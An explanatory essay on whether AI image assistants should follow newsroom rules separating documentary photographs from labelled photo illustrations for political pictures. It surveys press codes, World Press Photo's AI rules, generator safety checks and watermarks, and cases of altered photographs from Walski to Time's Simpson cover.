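# Should AI assistants follow the press's line between news photographs and photo illustrations when asked for political images?

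## What separates a news photograph from a photo illustration?

Newspapers, magazines and news agencies forbid invention in documentary photographs but allow it in photo illustrations. A documentary photograph is presented to viewers as a record of something that happened in front of a camera. A photo illustration is a picture, made from photographs or resembling them, that its maker has staged, combined or altered to express an idea. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which take requests in ordinary language and can send them to an image generator, now produce pictures that could pass for either. The companies that run them have to decide how to handle requests for political pictures.

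### Two pictures of one governor

Suppose a news agency photographer covers a governor's campaign rally. She takes a few hundred photographs and picks one in which the governor points into the crowd. She crops an empty strip from the left side, lightens the governor's face, which the stage lights had left in shadow, and files the picture. A month later, a magazine prepares a cover story on the state's collapsing budget. Its art director buys another photograph from the same rally, cuts out the governor and places the pointing figure on the bridge of a sinking ocean liner.

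Both pictures came from the same camera within minutes of each other and went through the same editing program, but they differ in what each publisher asks the reader to believe. A newspaper that prints the rally picture vouches that the governor stood on that stage and made that gesture while those people watched. The magazine uses the shipwreck picture to offer an opinion about a budget, and its art director has failed if readers think the governor was really at sea.

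The use of software is a poor guide to the difference, partly because people faked photographs long before software existed. *The Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), a study for the photojournalism organisation World Press Photo, describes how people in darkrooms put politicians' heads on other people's bodies and removed opponents who had fallen from favour. A genuine photograph can also mislead when someone attaches it to the wrong event. Campbell's example is the 2014 campaign for the schoolgirls whom the militant group Boko Haram had captured in Nigeria. The BBC and people on social media illustrated it with Ami Vitale's photographs of women in Guinea-Bissau.

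### Composites, staged pictures, captions and credits

A composite, or montage, is a single picture made from parts of two or more others. The magazine cover is a composite, and so is a rally picture to which the photographer has added supporters from another frame. A newspaper that ran the rally picture as news would be deceiving its readers. The term refers only to how a picture is made, so a publisher can use a composite honestly or deceptively.

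A staged picture shows a scene that someone arranged for the camera, and it needs no retouching. An editor could hire an actor who looks like the governor and photograph him in a car park with a suitcase of banknotes. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies*, a collection of 38 policies from newspapers, professional associations and websites, includes Kansas City Star guidelines that count both staged photographs and pictures altered in Photoshop as photo illustrations. Posed portraits get more leeway because viewers can tell that a governor who sits at a desk and looks into the lens is posing.

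Readers learn much of what a news picture shows from the words around it. The caption, which American newspapers also call the cutline, identifies the people, the place and the moment. A San Jose Mercury News policy, which Consumer Reports reprints, shows that a caption's accuracy can depend on its verb. If Clark Kent is sitting in his study only because a photographer asked him to, a caption can truthfully say that he is in his study, but not that he is working there.

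The words "photo illustration" often appear in the credit line, the short line, usually in small type, that names whoever made the picture. Burkholder's introduction to photojournalism ethics for the Canadian Journalism Foundation cites national guidelines under which journalists explain staging in the caption and label an altered image as a photo illustration.

### Why a brightened photograph is still a record

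The agency photographer changed her picture before she filed it, and no picture desk would object. Darkroom printers did the same with light and chemicals. They held light back from part of a print to keep it pale (dodging) or gave part of it extra light to darken it (burning). These changes were, and still are, meant to bring the picture closer to the scene. The Austin American-Statesman's policy, also in the Consumer Reports collection, describes the aim as "the closest possible likeness of what the photographer actually saw". A camera records a shadowed face under stage lights poorly, though a person in the front row could see it clearly.

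The argument for allowing cropping is that it leaves everything inside the new edge unchanged, and that every photograph already omits whatever lay outside the frame. But a tight crop around thirty cheering supporters in an otherwise empty arena would give readers a false idea of the rally, and several newspapers forbid crops that mislead.

Burkholder offers a good test case for the opposite kind of change. A hockey photographer catches a scramble in front of the goal, but a player's body hides the puck. The photographer could paste one in. There really was a puck in about that spot, so the edited picture might even give a better idea of the game. It would still be a false record, because the camera never captured the puck there and the reader would believe that it had.

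Digital cameras rely on processing to produce a photograph, so a documentary photograph can't be defined simply as one that nobody has processed. As Campbell explains, each element of a camera's sensor measures only the amount of light that reaches it through a red, green or blue filter. Software estimates the other two colours at that point from the neighbouring elements. If four neighbours have values of 38, 42, 44 and 36, the software can fill the gap with their average, 40. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are calculated this way. The camera, or the photographer's computer, then sets the white balance, contrast and sharpness. An editor therefore has no untouched original to compare with the published version.

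Professionals draw the line at changes to content. Campbell approached 95 people in 19 countries, including directors of photography, senior photo editors and specialists in detecting fakes, and 45 of them, in 15 countries, answered. All 45 rejected adding content to a news picture or removing it, but accepted small adjustments of tone, colour and crop. The sample is small, and Campbell drew it from well-regarded organisations, which may be stricter than the trade as a whole, but unanimity across 15 countries is still some evidence of a shared standard.

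None of the 45 could say where a small adjustment becomes an excessive one. They judged case by case and gave weight to how the photographer had seen the scene. World Press Photo's own contest applies both standards. In 2010 it disqualified Stepan Rudik for removing a detail from a photograph. He had also corrected the colour, straightened the picture and darkened its edges. By Campbell's account, those changes made the image what it was, but they were not the reason for his disqualification. Toning can still disqualify a picture if it is heavy enough to hide part of the scene, which has the same effect as deleting it. The 2014 jury rejected several entries for that reason.

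### What happens when someone asks an assistant for a picture

Suppose a user types a request for a photo of the governor at a packed rally that never happened. By the definition above, an assistant cannot make a documentary photograph from that request, however good its generator becomes, because no camera recorded the scene. It can make a photorealistic picture, one that looks as if a camera had taken it, and somebody can then present that picture to others as a record. If the user instead uploads a real photograph of a rally, the result may still be a record when the assistant only lightens the governor's face, but filling the empty seats makes it something like a composite.

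The companies differ in detail, but a request passes through roughly these steps:

1. The assistant reads the request and often rewrites it. OpenAI, in its instructions for developers, explains that the chat model revises the user's words automatically before the generator draws anything. In its example the user wants a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised version settles that the otter is wearing the scarf, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. The user had asked for none of that.
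2. Software checks the request against the company's rules. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety report on a version that came out before the company's November release, a language model first looks for requests that break policy and turns them down. A separate monitoring model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and can stop the process before the generator starts.
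3. The image generator draws the picture.
4. The monitoring model looks at the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it. A harmless-sounding request can produce a picture that breaks the rules, so a check on the words alone would miss some cases. Google Cloud describes filters on both the prompt and the finished image too.
5. The assistant delivers the picture, with or without marks of its origin.

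Those marks come in three forms. A visible label is a word or sign on or beside the picture. Provenance data is information stored with the image file about how, and with what tool, someone made it; the main industry standard is C2PA. An invisible watermark is a signal in the pixels that software can detect but a viewer cannot see. OpenAI adds C2PA data and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company uses both because the watermark can survive a screenshot, while the stored data can hold more information. Google now lets Gemini users switch off the small visible sparkle on their pictures, as Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* reports, but keeps the two hidden marks. The file the user receives has no caption or credit line.

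Step 1 deserves more attention than it usually gets. When a user asks for "the governor at a rally" without mentioning a style, the assistant may have to choose between a photographic look and a drawn one. It can therefore make the picture more or less like a news photograph without the user having thought about it.

The checks also redirect requests more often than they block them. OpenAI tested the system with prompts it had written to draw out forbidden pictures, including a set on political subjects. With one of its two generators, 90.4 percent of the political prompts led to a picture that the test counted as safe. The checks blocked another 9.2 percent, and 0.35 percent produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. OpenAI graded the results by machine and warns that some labels may be wrong.

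Nearly all of this has to happen without a person looking, whereas the art director with the ocean liner could ask a colleague whether readers would get the joke. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools produce 4 billion images a week, or about 6,600 a second.

### Four possible responses

An assistant asked for a political picture can fulfil the request by making the picture in the style the user asked for, restyle it by making a drawing or cartoon when the user wanted something realistic, or refuse. If it delivers a picture, whether realistic or drawn, it can also disclose that the picture is generated or altered, using a label, metadata, a watermark or a plain sentence.

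AI companies can respond differently to the same request. In October 2026, Pearl gave Gemini and ChatGPT the same prompt, asking for a photorealistic security-camera image of a person emptying a backpack full of ballots into a trash can outside a polling place in Duluth, Minnesota (*ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, 2026). Gemini refused. ChatGPT returned a cartoon, under a rule OpenAI had announced a week earlier for restyling some election requests.

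A picture editor would recognise the thinking behind the cartoon. Few people take a drawing for a record of an event, so drawing the scene keeps it from looking like evidence and still lets the user make a point. Should the line that editors draw between documentary photographs and photo illustrations determine when an assistant fulfils, restyles or refuses a request for a political image, or adds a disclosure? Applied directly, that line would allow the governor's ocean liner, probably with a label, and would stop the assistant from making a realistic photograph of a packed rally that never took place.

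Political imagery here means pictures of candidates and officeholders, voting and vote counting, protests, and government action such as a police raid or a military strike. A picture can qualify without showing anyone famous. The figure in Pearl's car park was no particular person, but the picture would still have been about an election.

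## What do press codes allow, forbid and label?

News organisations everywhere have much the same written rules for documentary photographs, but their rules for photo illustrations differ a good deal. Some editors will run a realistic fake if it is labelled, while others would reject it even with a prominent label. Much of what an assistant makes is of this disputed kind, since an image generator can easily produce a realistic picture with some form of disclosure.

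### Nothing added, moved or removed

In 1990 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, was moving from chemical darkrooms to computers. Its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent staff a short policy on using the new equipment, and Nieman Reports has reprinted it. Staff could burn, dodge, tone and crop, as in the darkroom, and remove scratches and dust, but they could never change a photograph's content "in any way". Alabiso wanted as little colour correction as possible, and captions had to disclose any abnormal colour or tone. Staff with questions had to ask a senior editor immediately.

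The policy is easy to apply because it lists techniques. An editor can check whether someone has cloned a patch of sky without first deciding what makes a photograph truthful. But people can misuse a permitted technique, for instance by burning a background until the people in it disappear. The Charlotte Observer's policy, in the Consumer Reports collection, prohibits this by forbidding staff to burn down a background under any circumstance. AP's own 2003 policy, in the same collection, is its 1990 text with a few words updated.

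The New York Times has almost the same rule. Its integrity guidelines, which its staff handbook *Ethical Journalism* (2004) dates to May 1999, require images that "purport to depict reality" to be "genuine in every way". Nobody may add, rearrange, reverse, distort or remove people or objects in a scene, and photographers may not pose news situations. The guidelines allow minimal adjustments of colour and grey, and cropping that only trims the outer edges.

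AP's ban covers every photograph it handles, while the Times's covers only pictures that purport to show reality. The Times controls its own pages, but AP supplies other publishers, who write their own headlines and put the pictures where they like, so AP can't rely on the page to make clear that something is a joke.

Smaller papers' codes address specific cases. A Norfolk Virginian-Pilot photographer who misses a wife hugging her husband at a ship's homecoming may not ask her to do it again. The paper also forbids deleting a telephone line to tidy a scene or adding sky to make room for type. The York Daily Record forbids its staff to arrange debris at an accident. The Arizona Republic lets editors obscure the face of a victim or an undercover police officer, but the caption has to explain the change. Outlets disagree most about posing. According to the Online News Association's *Photos and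 video*, a guide to newsroom ethics, some let photographers pose or re-enact events, while others consider that bad policy and expect the caption to disclose any re-enactment.

The National Press Photographers Association, the main American body for the profession, has worded its rule in two ways. An older statement, which appears in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, treats changing a photograph's editorial content "in any degree" as a breach of ethics. The association's 2004 code forbids manipulation that "can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". A photographer who removed a stray drinks can from the edge of a portrait could argue under the 2004 code that the change misled nobody, but he would have no defence under the older statement or under AP's rules.

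### Three rules for photo illustrations

Most of the newspaper policies in the Consumer Reports collection date from 1999 to 2006, well before AI could generate a convincing photograph from a text prompt. The editors who wrote them were thinking of skilled art directors, who could already make one in an afternoon with Photoshop. About a dozen policies require only that the paper label a photo illustration. Another eight or so also require the picture itself to be recognisable as an invention.

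More lenient codes allow an altered picture to run if a label identifies it as altered. Hearst Newspapers forbids material alteration of photographs "unless clearly labeled as such". The Society of Professional Journalists wrote in its voluntary 1996 code, "Label montages and photo illustrations." In its current code, from 2014, it still asks journalists to label illustrations clearly. The City University of New York's journalism school combines strict and lenient rules for its students. Its *Veracity of Photos and Graphics* repeats the Times's demand that pictures of reality be "genuine in every way", but allows photo illustrations with a clear label.

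None of these codes limits how realistic a labelled picture may be. Read literally, Hearst's sentence allows altered photographs as well as illustrations, so an editor could paste extra supporters into a photograph of a rally and print it on a news page under a label, though presumably nobody at Hearst meant that. The rule's advantage is that anyone can check whether a paper has followed it, because the label is either there or missing, whereas viewers can disagree about whether a picture is obviously fake.

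Some editors accepted that difficulty and adopted the stricter rule that a photo illustration must be both obvious and labelled. Newsday permits a photo illustration that distorts reality only if it is clearly labelled and so exaggerated that "no reasonable reader will be deceived". The Charlotte Observer requires a label and a picture that readers could not confuse with a documentary image. The Kansas City Star forbids digitally altered photos that look like a real photo or situation. NPR's *Special Section*, the visual journalism part of the American public broadcaster's handbook, has a similar rule for fictional images that include photographs. Viewers must be able to see that they are looking at an illustration, and the caption must explain it.

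The Orlando Sentinel has the most practical rule. Every photo illustration must contain "an element of the absurd", exaggerated enough that readers could not mistake the picture for a documentary photo. An editor can check this by asking the art director to point to the absurd part, which is much easier than debating what a reasonable reader would think.

The Daily Press of Newport News, Virginia, gives the fullest reason for demanding both. Its editors said that a photograph can leave a false impression "quickly and from a distance", before anyone reads small type. They also thought that readers understand hand-drawn illustrations to be unreal but have trouble with photographic ones. So they told staff who wanted to stylise a photograph of a celebrity to "mangle it enough" that nobody could take it for a straight picture, and to make sure the result looked deliberate and not like bad printing.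 OpenAI's practice of answering some election requests with cartoons rests on a similar view of drawings. The newspaper cited no experiments to show whether viewers really behave this way.

The Washington Post went further. Its policy allows technology to create new kinds of imagery only where the result is clearly fictional, and says the paper should not use a picture that needs a caption to explain that its content isn't real. The St. Petersburg Times came close to this position, telling staff always to identify illustrations but warning that captions and credits "cannot be a crutch" for a picture that leaves the wrong impression.

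The New York Times guidelines of 1999 fall between these positions. In collages, montages and fanciful contrived scenes, the paper's intervention should be "unmistakable to the reader", and captions and credits should acknowledge it further "if the slightest doubt is possible". A picture therefore needs a label unless it is so plainly absurd that no reader could be in doubt. The guidelines don't settle what to do when only the caption makes the intervention unmistakable. Doubtful cases go to the design director, the news desk or one of the paper's top editors.

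By 2009 the Times had become stricter about labels. William Schmidt, a deputy managing editor, wrote to all freelance photographers after the paper's magazine had published digitally altered pictures as straight photographs. His memo, reprinted in Photocritic International's *NY Times Photo Ethics Policy Meets Edgar Martins*, quotes a revised passage of the guidelines, which says that a photograph that does the job of a commissioned drawing "must always be clearly labeled as a photo illustration". The requirement covers collages, montages, digitally altered photographs and most scenes with artificially arranged people or things, but exempts portraits and still lifes. The passage is more permissive about appearance than before, because it no longer requires the intervention to be unmistakable.

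### Two party leaders arm-wrestling

Suppose two party leaders are deadlocked over a budget. A newspaper's art director takes a photograph of two men arm-wrestling in a plain committee room, replaces their heads with the leaders', and matches the light and skin tones so that the edit doesn't show. He labels the picture "Photo illustration" in a small credit underneath. He means it as a metaphor, and most readers will probably see it that way. But politicians do odder things at charity events, so someone glancing at the page could reasonably conclude that the two leaders had actually arm-wrestled for the cameras.

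A Hearst paper can run the picture of party leaders arm-wrestling because the credit identifies it, and the Society of Professional Journalists' code also allows it. The Charlotte Observer and the Kansas City Star would have to turn it down, since it looks like a real photograph of a real situation. Newsday's editors might disagree about it, because one of them could insist that no reasonable reader would believe the scene. Orlando's editors would have less to argue about, because nothing in the picture is absurd enough to rule out a real photograph. The Washington Post's rule excludes the picture, because readers could tell only from the credit line that it isn't a real photograph.

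The art director could try again, giving each leader a forearm as thick as an oak trunk and showing the table splintering beneath them. The picture would then have the element of the absurd that Orlando requires, so Orlando could publish it with a label. Under the Post's test, the picture would no longer depend on a caption. Hearst's rule would still require the label, even though it would repeat what readers could see for themselves.

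The Austin American-Statesman has the loosest arrangement of all, because it joins the two conditions with "or". Photo illustrations there are either labelled or such obvious departures from reality that any reader would know. Here is how the main positions treat four versions of the picture, assuming that the right editors have approved it and that it accompanies a suitable kind of story:

| Rule | Realistic, no label | Realistic, labelled | Absurd, no label | Absurd, labelled |
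|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-is-enough (Hearst) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Label or obviousness (Austin) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious-and-labelled (Orlando) | No | No | No | Yes |
| No-caption-needed (Washington Post) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York Times, 1999 | No | Doubtful | Yes, if nobody could be in doubt | Yes |

Every rule forbids realistic pictures without a label and allows absurd pictures with one, so an AI assistant could safely follow the press in those two cases. The rules differ on photorealistic pictures with a label, so the company would have to choose between Hearst's rule and the Post's.

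### Who approves the picture, and on which page

Many newspaper codes also require a particular person to approve an illustration before publication. At the Los Angeles Times, photographers and designers need a senior photography editor's approval before they start on a photo illustration. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution made one man, John Glenn, responsible for approval. The Fort Wayne Journal-Gazette requires the editor or managing editor to approve any manipulated photo, and says the paper should explain the technique or the extent of the alteration to readers. The Washington Post advises anyone who wants to alter a photo to ask first whether it is really a good idea and whether other people get the joke, and then to "kick the idea up to the next editing level."

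These procedures make a vague standard workable. "No reasonable reader will be deceived" is hard to apply alone, but a designer can show the page to three colleagues and see whether it misleads them. The senior editor also has a reason to be careful, because she will answer the complaints.

Codes also restrict where photo illustrations can run. The Post allows photographic collage only with stories where the art can be impressionistic or interpretive, and never with news stories. That rule alone would keep even the oak-trunk forearms out of a news report on the budget talks, though they might suit an analysis of why the talks keep failing. The Lincoln Journal Star allows photo illustrations with feature stories. The Orlando Sentinel accepts them where the subject is complex, abstract or hard to photograph, and the Dallas Morning News tells its editors to use them sparingly. The editors at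 Newport News observed that a picture might be acceptable on the cover of a weekend magazine for young readers but unethical on the front page.

Tom Wheeler, who taught journalism at the University of Oregon, turned this sensitivity to where a picture appears into a general test in his 2002 book *Phototruth or Photofiction?*. He argued that people who look at photographs in non-fiction publications have a "qualified expectation of reality". They expect the scene to have existed, but they know that photographers crop and adjust pictures and that people pose for portraits, and they expect less literal truth from some kinds of page than from others. Under Wheeler's test, the editor asks what viewers will expect of a picture where it appears, and whether the picture meets that expectation. If it doesn't, the editor has to make the fiction obvious or disclose it properly.

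The realistic arm-wrestling picture fails the test on a front page, where readers expect a photograph of two party leaders to show something the leaders did. The same picture passes on the cover of a satirical magazine that prints a doctored politician every week, because regular readers expect doctoring. Two editors can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same picture without either being careless, which a fixed list of permitted techniques, like AP's, can't account for.

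The test has two weaknesses. Editors have to guess what readers expect, and they spend far more time looking at manipulated pictures than readers do. They also have to know where the picture will appear. When someone posts the satirical cover without the magazine's name, the new viewers expect something different, and nobody applies the test again.

### What newsrooms allow AI to do

When generative AI arrived, newsrooms had to decide whether these rules were still enough. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* set out AP's answer in August 2023. AP does not alter elements of its photos, video or audio, so its staff may not use generative AI to add or remove any. AP also promised not to transmit AI-generated images that it suspects or knows to be "false depictions of reality". It makes an exception when an AI-generated illustration or work of art is itself the subject of a news story,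 if the caption clearly labels it.

That exception is narrow. Suppose a fake picture of a governor's arrest spreads online and AP reports on the hoax. The agency can show subscribers the fake, with a label, as evidence of what people were sharing. It could not commission a similar picture to illustrate a story about the governor's legal troubles. Bauder (2023) reported in *AP creates AI guidelines* a broader rule that staff could not use AI to create publishable images for the news service. AP has since revised its AI guidelines, but the new uses reported in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) are all work with information and words, such as early-stage research, translation, transcription and headlines.

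Two accounts of the New York Times's staff rules conflict, though both derive from training material that the news site Semafor reported on in early 2025. According to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*, staff may not use AI to generate images or videos for publication "without labelling", which would allow them if labelled. TechSpot reported a complete ban on AI-generated images and videos in stories. The rule for freelancers is clear. Harrison Dupré, writing for Futurism, quotes a May 2026 email in which the paper reminded them not to submit material containing anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI tools. That wording makes no exception for photo illustrations or labelled images.

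A ban on AI enhancement is hard to obey when photographers can't tell whether their software is using AI. In late November 2026 the Times told contributing photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. According to Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*, the paper feared that AI features could affect pictures without the photographer realising. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, adds that the director of photography, Meaghan Looram, and one of her deputies, Josh Haner, issued the instruction, and that it covers release 28.0.0 and every later update, at least for now. In 1990 Alabiso could tell his staff which techniques to use and assume that they would know when they were using them, but the Times has now had to restrict specific versions of the software.

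Other newspapers are similarly strict about their own pictures. The Guardian's code, quoted in MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*, opposes inserting AI-generated text or images directly into published journalism outside "exceptional and specific circumstances". Japan's Asahi Shimbun adopted guidelines on 1 November 2026 that divide AI use into support, organisation and generation, and promise readers an explanation when generation plays a large part. But the paper does not use images or videos that its reporters have made with AI, Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026) reports.

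The Philadelphia Inquirer is more open to AI in illustration. Its policy bars staff from ever using AI to alter news photography or video, and the paper promises to disclose any known use of AI in "illustration, photo-illustration or other visuals". The paper has kept the old division between records and illustrations, and accepts AI in illustrations if its use is disclosed.

In 2026, partly because of AI, the ethics committee of the Society of Professional Journalists drafted a revised code that sets a general duty rather than a rule specifically for images. A new line, quoted in ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), makes journalists ethically responsible for their work "regardless of tools and technologies used". Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* points out that this line does not mention AI by name. The committee aimed to give the society's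 board its recommendations by the end of 2026, and according to Phoenix SPJ's *SPJ to review its nearly 100-year-old Code of Ethics* (2025), members would vote on any changes the board approved. A general duty should stay useful longer than a list of products, but it does not help an editor decide whether a generated picture of two arm-wrestling politicians may run.

### World Press Photo's reversal

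World Press Photo tried to include generated pictures in its contest, then abandoned the attempt. The contest already had rules on altered photographs. The first took effect in 2009, according to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*, and since 2014 the contest has required photographers who reach the second-to-last round to submit their original camera files. The organisation revised its rules again for the 2016 contest after an international consultation.

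In 2023 World Press Photo explained that a photograph "captures light on a sensor or film" and records a physical moment, so generative tools cannot create photographs, only "photo-like" images that people easily mistake for them. It still planned to accept AI-generated images in its Open Format category, which encourages unconventional techniques. The two positions are consistent because a contest can exclude generated images from its photograph categories and still welcome them, openly identified, in a category for experiments. A newspaper uses roughly the same reasoning to justify running a photo illustration in its magazine while banning one from the front page.

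Scores of photojournalists signed an open letter complaining that the decision undermined them and that World Press Photo was promoting AI images on its Instagram feed, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023). The organisation gave way in November 2023. Its revised rules barred wholly generated images and generative fill, in which software invents part of a picture, from Open Format as well, according to DIYPhotography's *World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI-generated imagery*.

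The contest's 2026 entry rules, quoted in TechYes' *Prestigious photo contest answers what is a photo*, keep the ban. They require every photograph to come from a camera and automatically disqualify any entry that uses synthetic images or generative fill. The 2026 Photo of the Year, Carol Guzy's *Separated by ICE*, shows government action, so its value depends on a photographer having been there.

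The World Press Photo contest allows some tools that use AI. Its *What counts as manipulation* permits limited noise reduction, automatic adjustment of levels, colour and contrast, and tools that select an object so that the photographer can adjust it separately. The organisers and the jury decide how much is too much. AI-powered enlargers such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI break the rules immediately, because they introduce new information. If a distant protester's face covers only twelve pixels, for example, an enlarger may produce a sharp, plausible face with details that the camera never recorded. These rules follow AP's distinction between tone and content, since they let a tool change how recorded information looks but not add to it.

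### Is a generated picture a photo illustration?

None of these codes clearly classifies a wholly generated photorealistic picture as a photo illustration. The Philadelphia Inquirer comes closest, because it lists photo illustrations among the visuals in which it will disclose AI use. But that use could be limited to extending the background of a real photograph, so the promise to disclose doesn't establish that a picture containing no photograph is also a photo illustration. If the reported Times staff rule does permit labelled generated images, it doesn't specify what kind of picture they are. World Press Photo does not consider generated images photographs and has excluded them from its contest entirely since 2023.

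The older definitions don't fit AI-generated images well either. The Virginian-Pilot calls a photo illustration a "type of photograph". The Kansas City Star's definition begins with staged or produced scenes that a camera then documents, and NPR's rule concerns fictional images "that include photos". This wording doesn't cover a picture that merely resembles a photograph, probably because nobody writing in those years expected to need it. The old Washington Post policy happens to fit better, because "new kinds of imagery" is broad enough to include the output of an image generator. Under the policy's no-caption-needed rule, that output would be acceptable only if it was clearly fictional. A photorealistic picture of a politician doing something he never did would fail, even with a label.

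So a company can't simply copy what the press does with generated political pictures. It could extend the old photo illustration rules to them by analogy, which seems reasonable, because those rules are meant to stop viewers from mistaking an invented scene for a real one, and a generated picture can mislead them as much as a composite can. Or it could copy the newsroom bans on AI images, but those bans serve other purposes too. The Guardian's code cites bias, ownership, plagiarism and intellectual property as well as errors, and the Times told its freelancers that their work must be "the product of human creativity and craft". A newspaper may have good reasons to insist on human work in its own pages, but those reasons don't justify an assistant refusing to make a picture of a governor on a sinking ocean liner.

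## What went wrong in the best-known cases?

Newspapers have fired photographers over altered pictures, and magazines have apologised to readers for them. These cases offer some evidence on whether a label makes a realistic invented picture acceptable, a question on which the press codes disagree. The facts that matter in each case are what somebody changed, what label ran and where, whether a viewer could have noticed, and what happened afterwards.

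### Two war photographs

On 31 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page photograph by its staff photographer Brian Walski. It shows a British soldier near Basra standing over a group of Iraqi civilians, most prominently a man with a child in his arms. According to the caption, which the Bronx Documentary Center's *Iraq* reproduces, the soldier was ordering people to "hit the dirt as Iraqi forces open fire".

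Walski had made the picture from two frames he took moments apart. *Altered Photos Break Public's Trust in Media* (Frank, 2003) compares it with the originals. The soldier's pose is more dramatic in one frame, and the man with the child is easier to see in the other. In the composite the two men seem to be dealing with each other, and an armed soldier facing a man with a child looks menacing even if he means no harm. Walski said he had only wanted a better composition, but he had also created an encounter that neither frame recorded in that form.

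The photograph ran without a label because Walski had told nobody at the Los Angeles Times that he had altered it. Several civilians in the background appear twice, but professionals missed this. According to Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, Thom McGuire, a senior editor at the Hartford Courant, picked the photograph after editing about 500 others that night. He liked it so much that he called the Times for more caption information, then ran it across six columns of his front page. A Courant employee who was looking through pictures for a friend noticed the duplication. McGuire enlarged the image by about 600 percent and asked the Times to investigate. The director of photography there at first hoped for a technical explanation, such as a satellite glitch.

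The Los Angeles Times fired Walski the next day. Its *Editor's Note* explained what he had done, and the paper reprinted the composite beside the two originals so readers could compare them.

Three years later Reuters had a similar problem with Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer covering the war between Israel and Hezbollah. On 5 August 2006 he supplied a photograph of Beirut after an Israeli air raid. He had copied part of the smoke and pasted it back in to make the plume bigger. The caption mentioned only billowing smoke and flattened buildings. This time viewers could tell, and bloggers who already distrusted the mainstream press exposed the picture within a day or so. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR 2006) considered the editing clumsy and judged that it made the damage look twice as bad as it was.

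Reuters had checked the picture only briefly. Garry Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) that an editor had "looked at it and coded it and sent it to our clients". Reuters then found a second altered picture, in which an Israeli jet released three flares where the original had one. Hajj denied deliberate manipulation. According to the NZ Herald, he said he had been trying to remove dust marks and had made mistakes in bad light. That is unlikely to explain the two added flares.

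Reuters dropped Hajj and withdrew all 920 of his photographs that it held, Fox News reported. The agency had found fault with two. It removed the rest as a precaution because its editors no longer felt able to vouch for them.

Hershorn believed that Hajj had wanted a better picture, not a political statement, and Walski explained his own alteration in much the same way. If so, neither man set out to spread propaganda. The ban on changing content still applied to both, which is an advantage of a rule that ignores motive. A label is no real remedy here, because a photographer who admitted to adding smoke would never have sold the picture as news.

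### Labels in small type

On 16 February 1994 New York Newsday filled its front page with a picture of the figure skaters Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan side by side on the ice. Their rivalry was national news because associates of Harding's former husband had arranged an attack on Kerrigan the month before. They were about to practise together for the first time at the Winter Olympics, and the paper had joined separate photographs to show the meeting in advance.

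New York Newsday disclosed that its picture of the skaters together was a composite. Under the headline "Fire on Ice", a smaller line said that the skaters were "to Meet at Practice", and a still smaller caption said that they "appear to skate together in this New York Newsday composite illustration". A careful reader could have worked it out from the future tense. By Frank's account, the editors approved the page because they thought the explanation was sufficient. But the picture overwhelmed the words, and when Anthony Marro, the paper's editor, picked up his copy the next morning, he thought, "Uh-oh." Critics attacked the paper at once. The acting dean of Columbia's journalism school objected that a composite was not the truth.

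The Newsday page is the best piece of evidence against the rule that a label is enough. The label was accurate and on the same page as the picture, but the editor responsible for both still expected readers to be fooled. This evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody measured how many readers were fooled. The caption could also have been plainer, since "appear to skate together" is an odd phrase for something that had not happened. A line in headline type might have worked.

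Four months later, Time magazine put O. J. Simpson on its cover. The former American football star had just become the suspect in the murder of his ex-wife and her friend. Time already had a commissioned painting and a stack of photographs to choose from when the Los Angeles police released his mug shot at 2 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. The magazine gave the mug shot to Matt Mahurin, an artist who made computerised portraits from photographs, according to managing editor James Gaines in Time's *To Our Readers* (1994). With a few hours to work, Mahurin darkened Simpson's skin and stubble, blurred the edges of his face and lightened the background.

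Poynter (2020) notes that Time called the result an illustration only on an inside page. People at a newsstand could tell that something was wrong only because Newsweek had used the same mug shot, unaltered, that week. In The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For ‘Manipulated’ O.J. Cover* (1994), Merrill McLoughlin, co-editor of the rival U.S. News & World Report, said the public would probably have taken the picture for the real mug shot if Time alone had run it. She had a competitor's motive, but it is hard to disagree with her. Gaines praised the way Mahurin had "subtly smoothed" the harshness of the original. Subtle changes to a police photograph are the opposite of the "element of the absurd" that the Orlando Sentinel asks for.

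Critics objected to what the altered image implied as well as to the deception. Sheila Stainback, vice president of the National Association of Black Journalists, asked why Simpson had to be darker and said the change played into a menacing image of black men. Others thought it made him look guilty before any trial. Gaines answered that neither the magazine nor the artist had intended any racial meaning, and that one could call it racist to assume blacker means more sinister. But he regretted the offence and wrote that he had "never been so wrong" about how people would receive a cover. According to the Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ*, an edition with the unaltered photograph quietly replaced the first one on newsstands.

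A large label on the cover would have addressed the objection that the mug shot was doctored, but not Stainback's objection, since she already knew that an artist had changed the picture. A more obviously unreal style would not have helped much either, because a cartoonist who exaggerated Simpson's skin colour would have faced the same objection as hers, perhaps in a stronger form.

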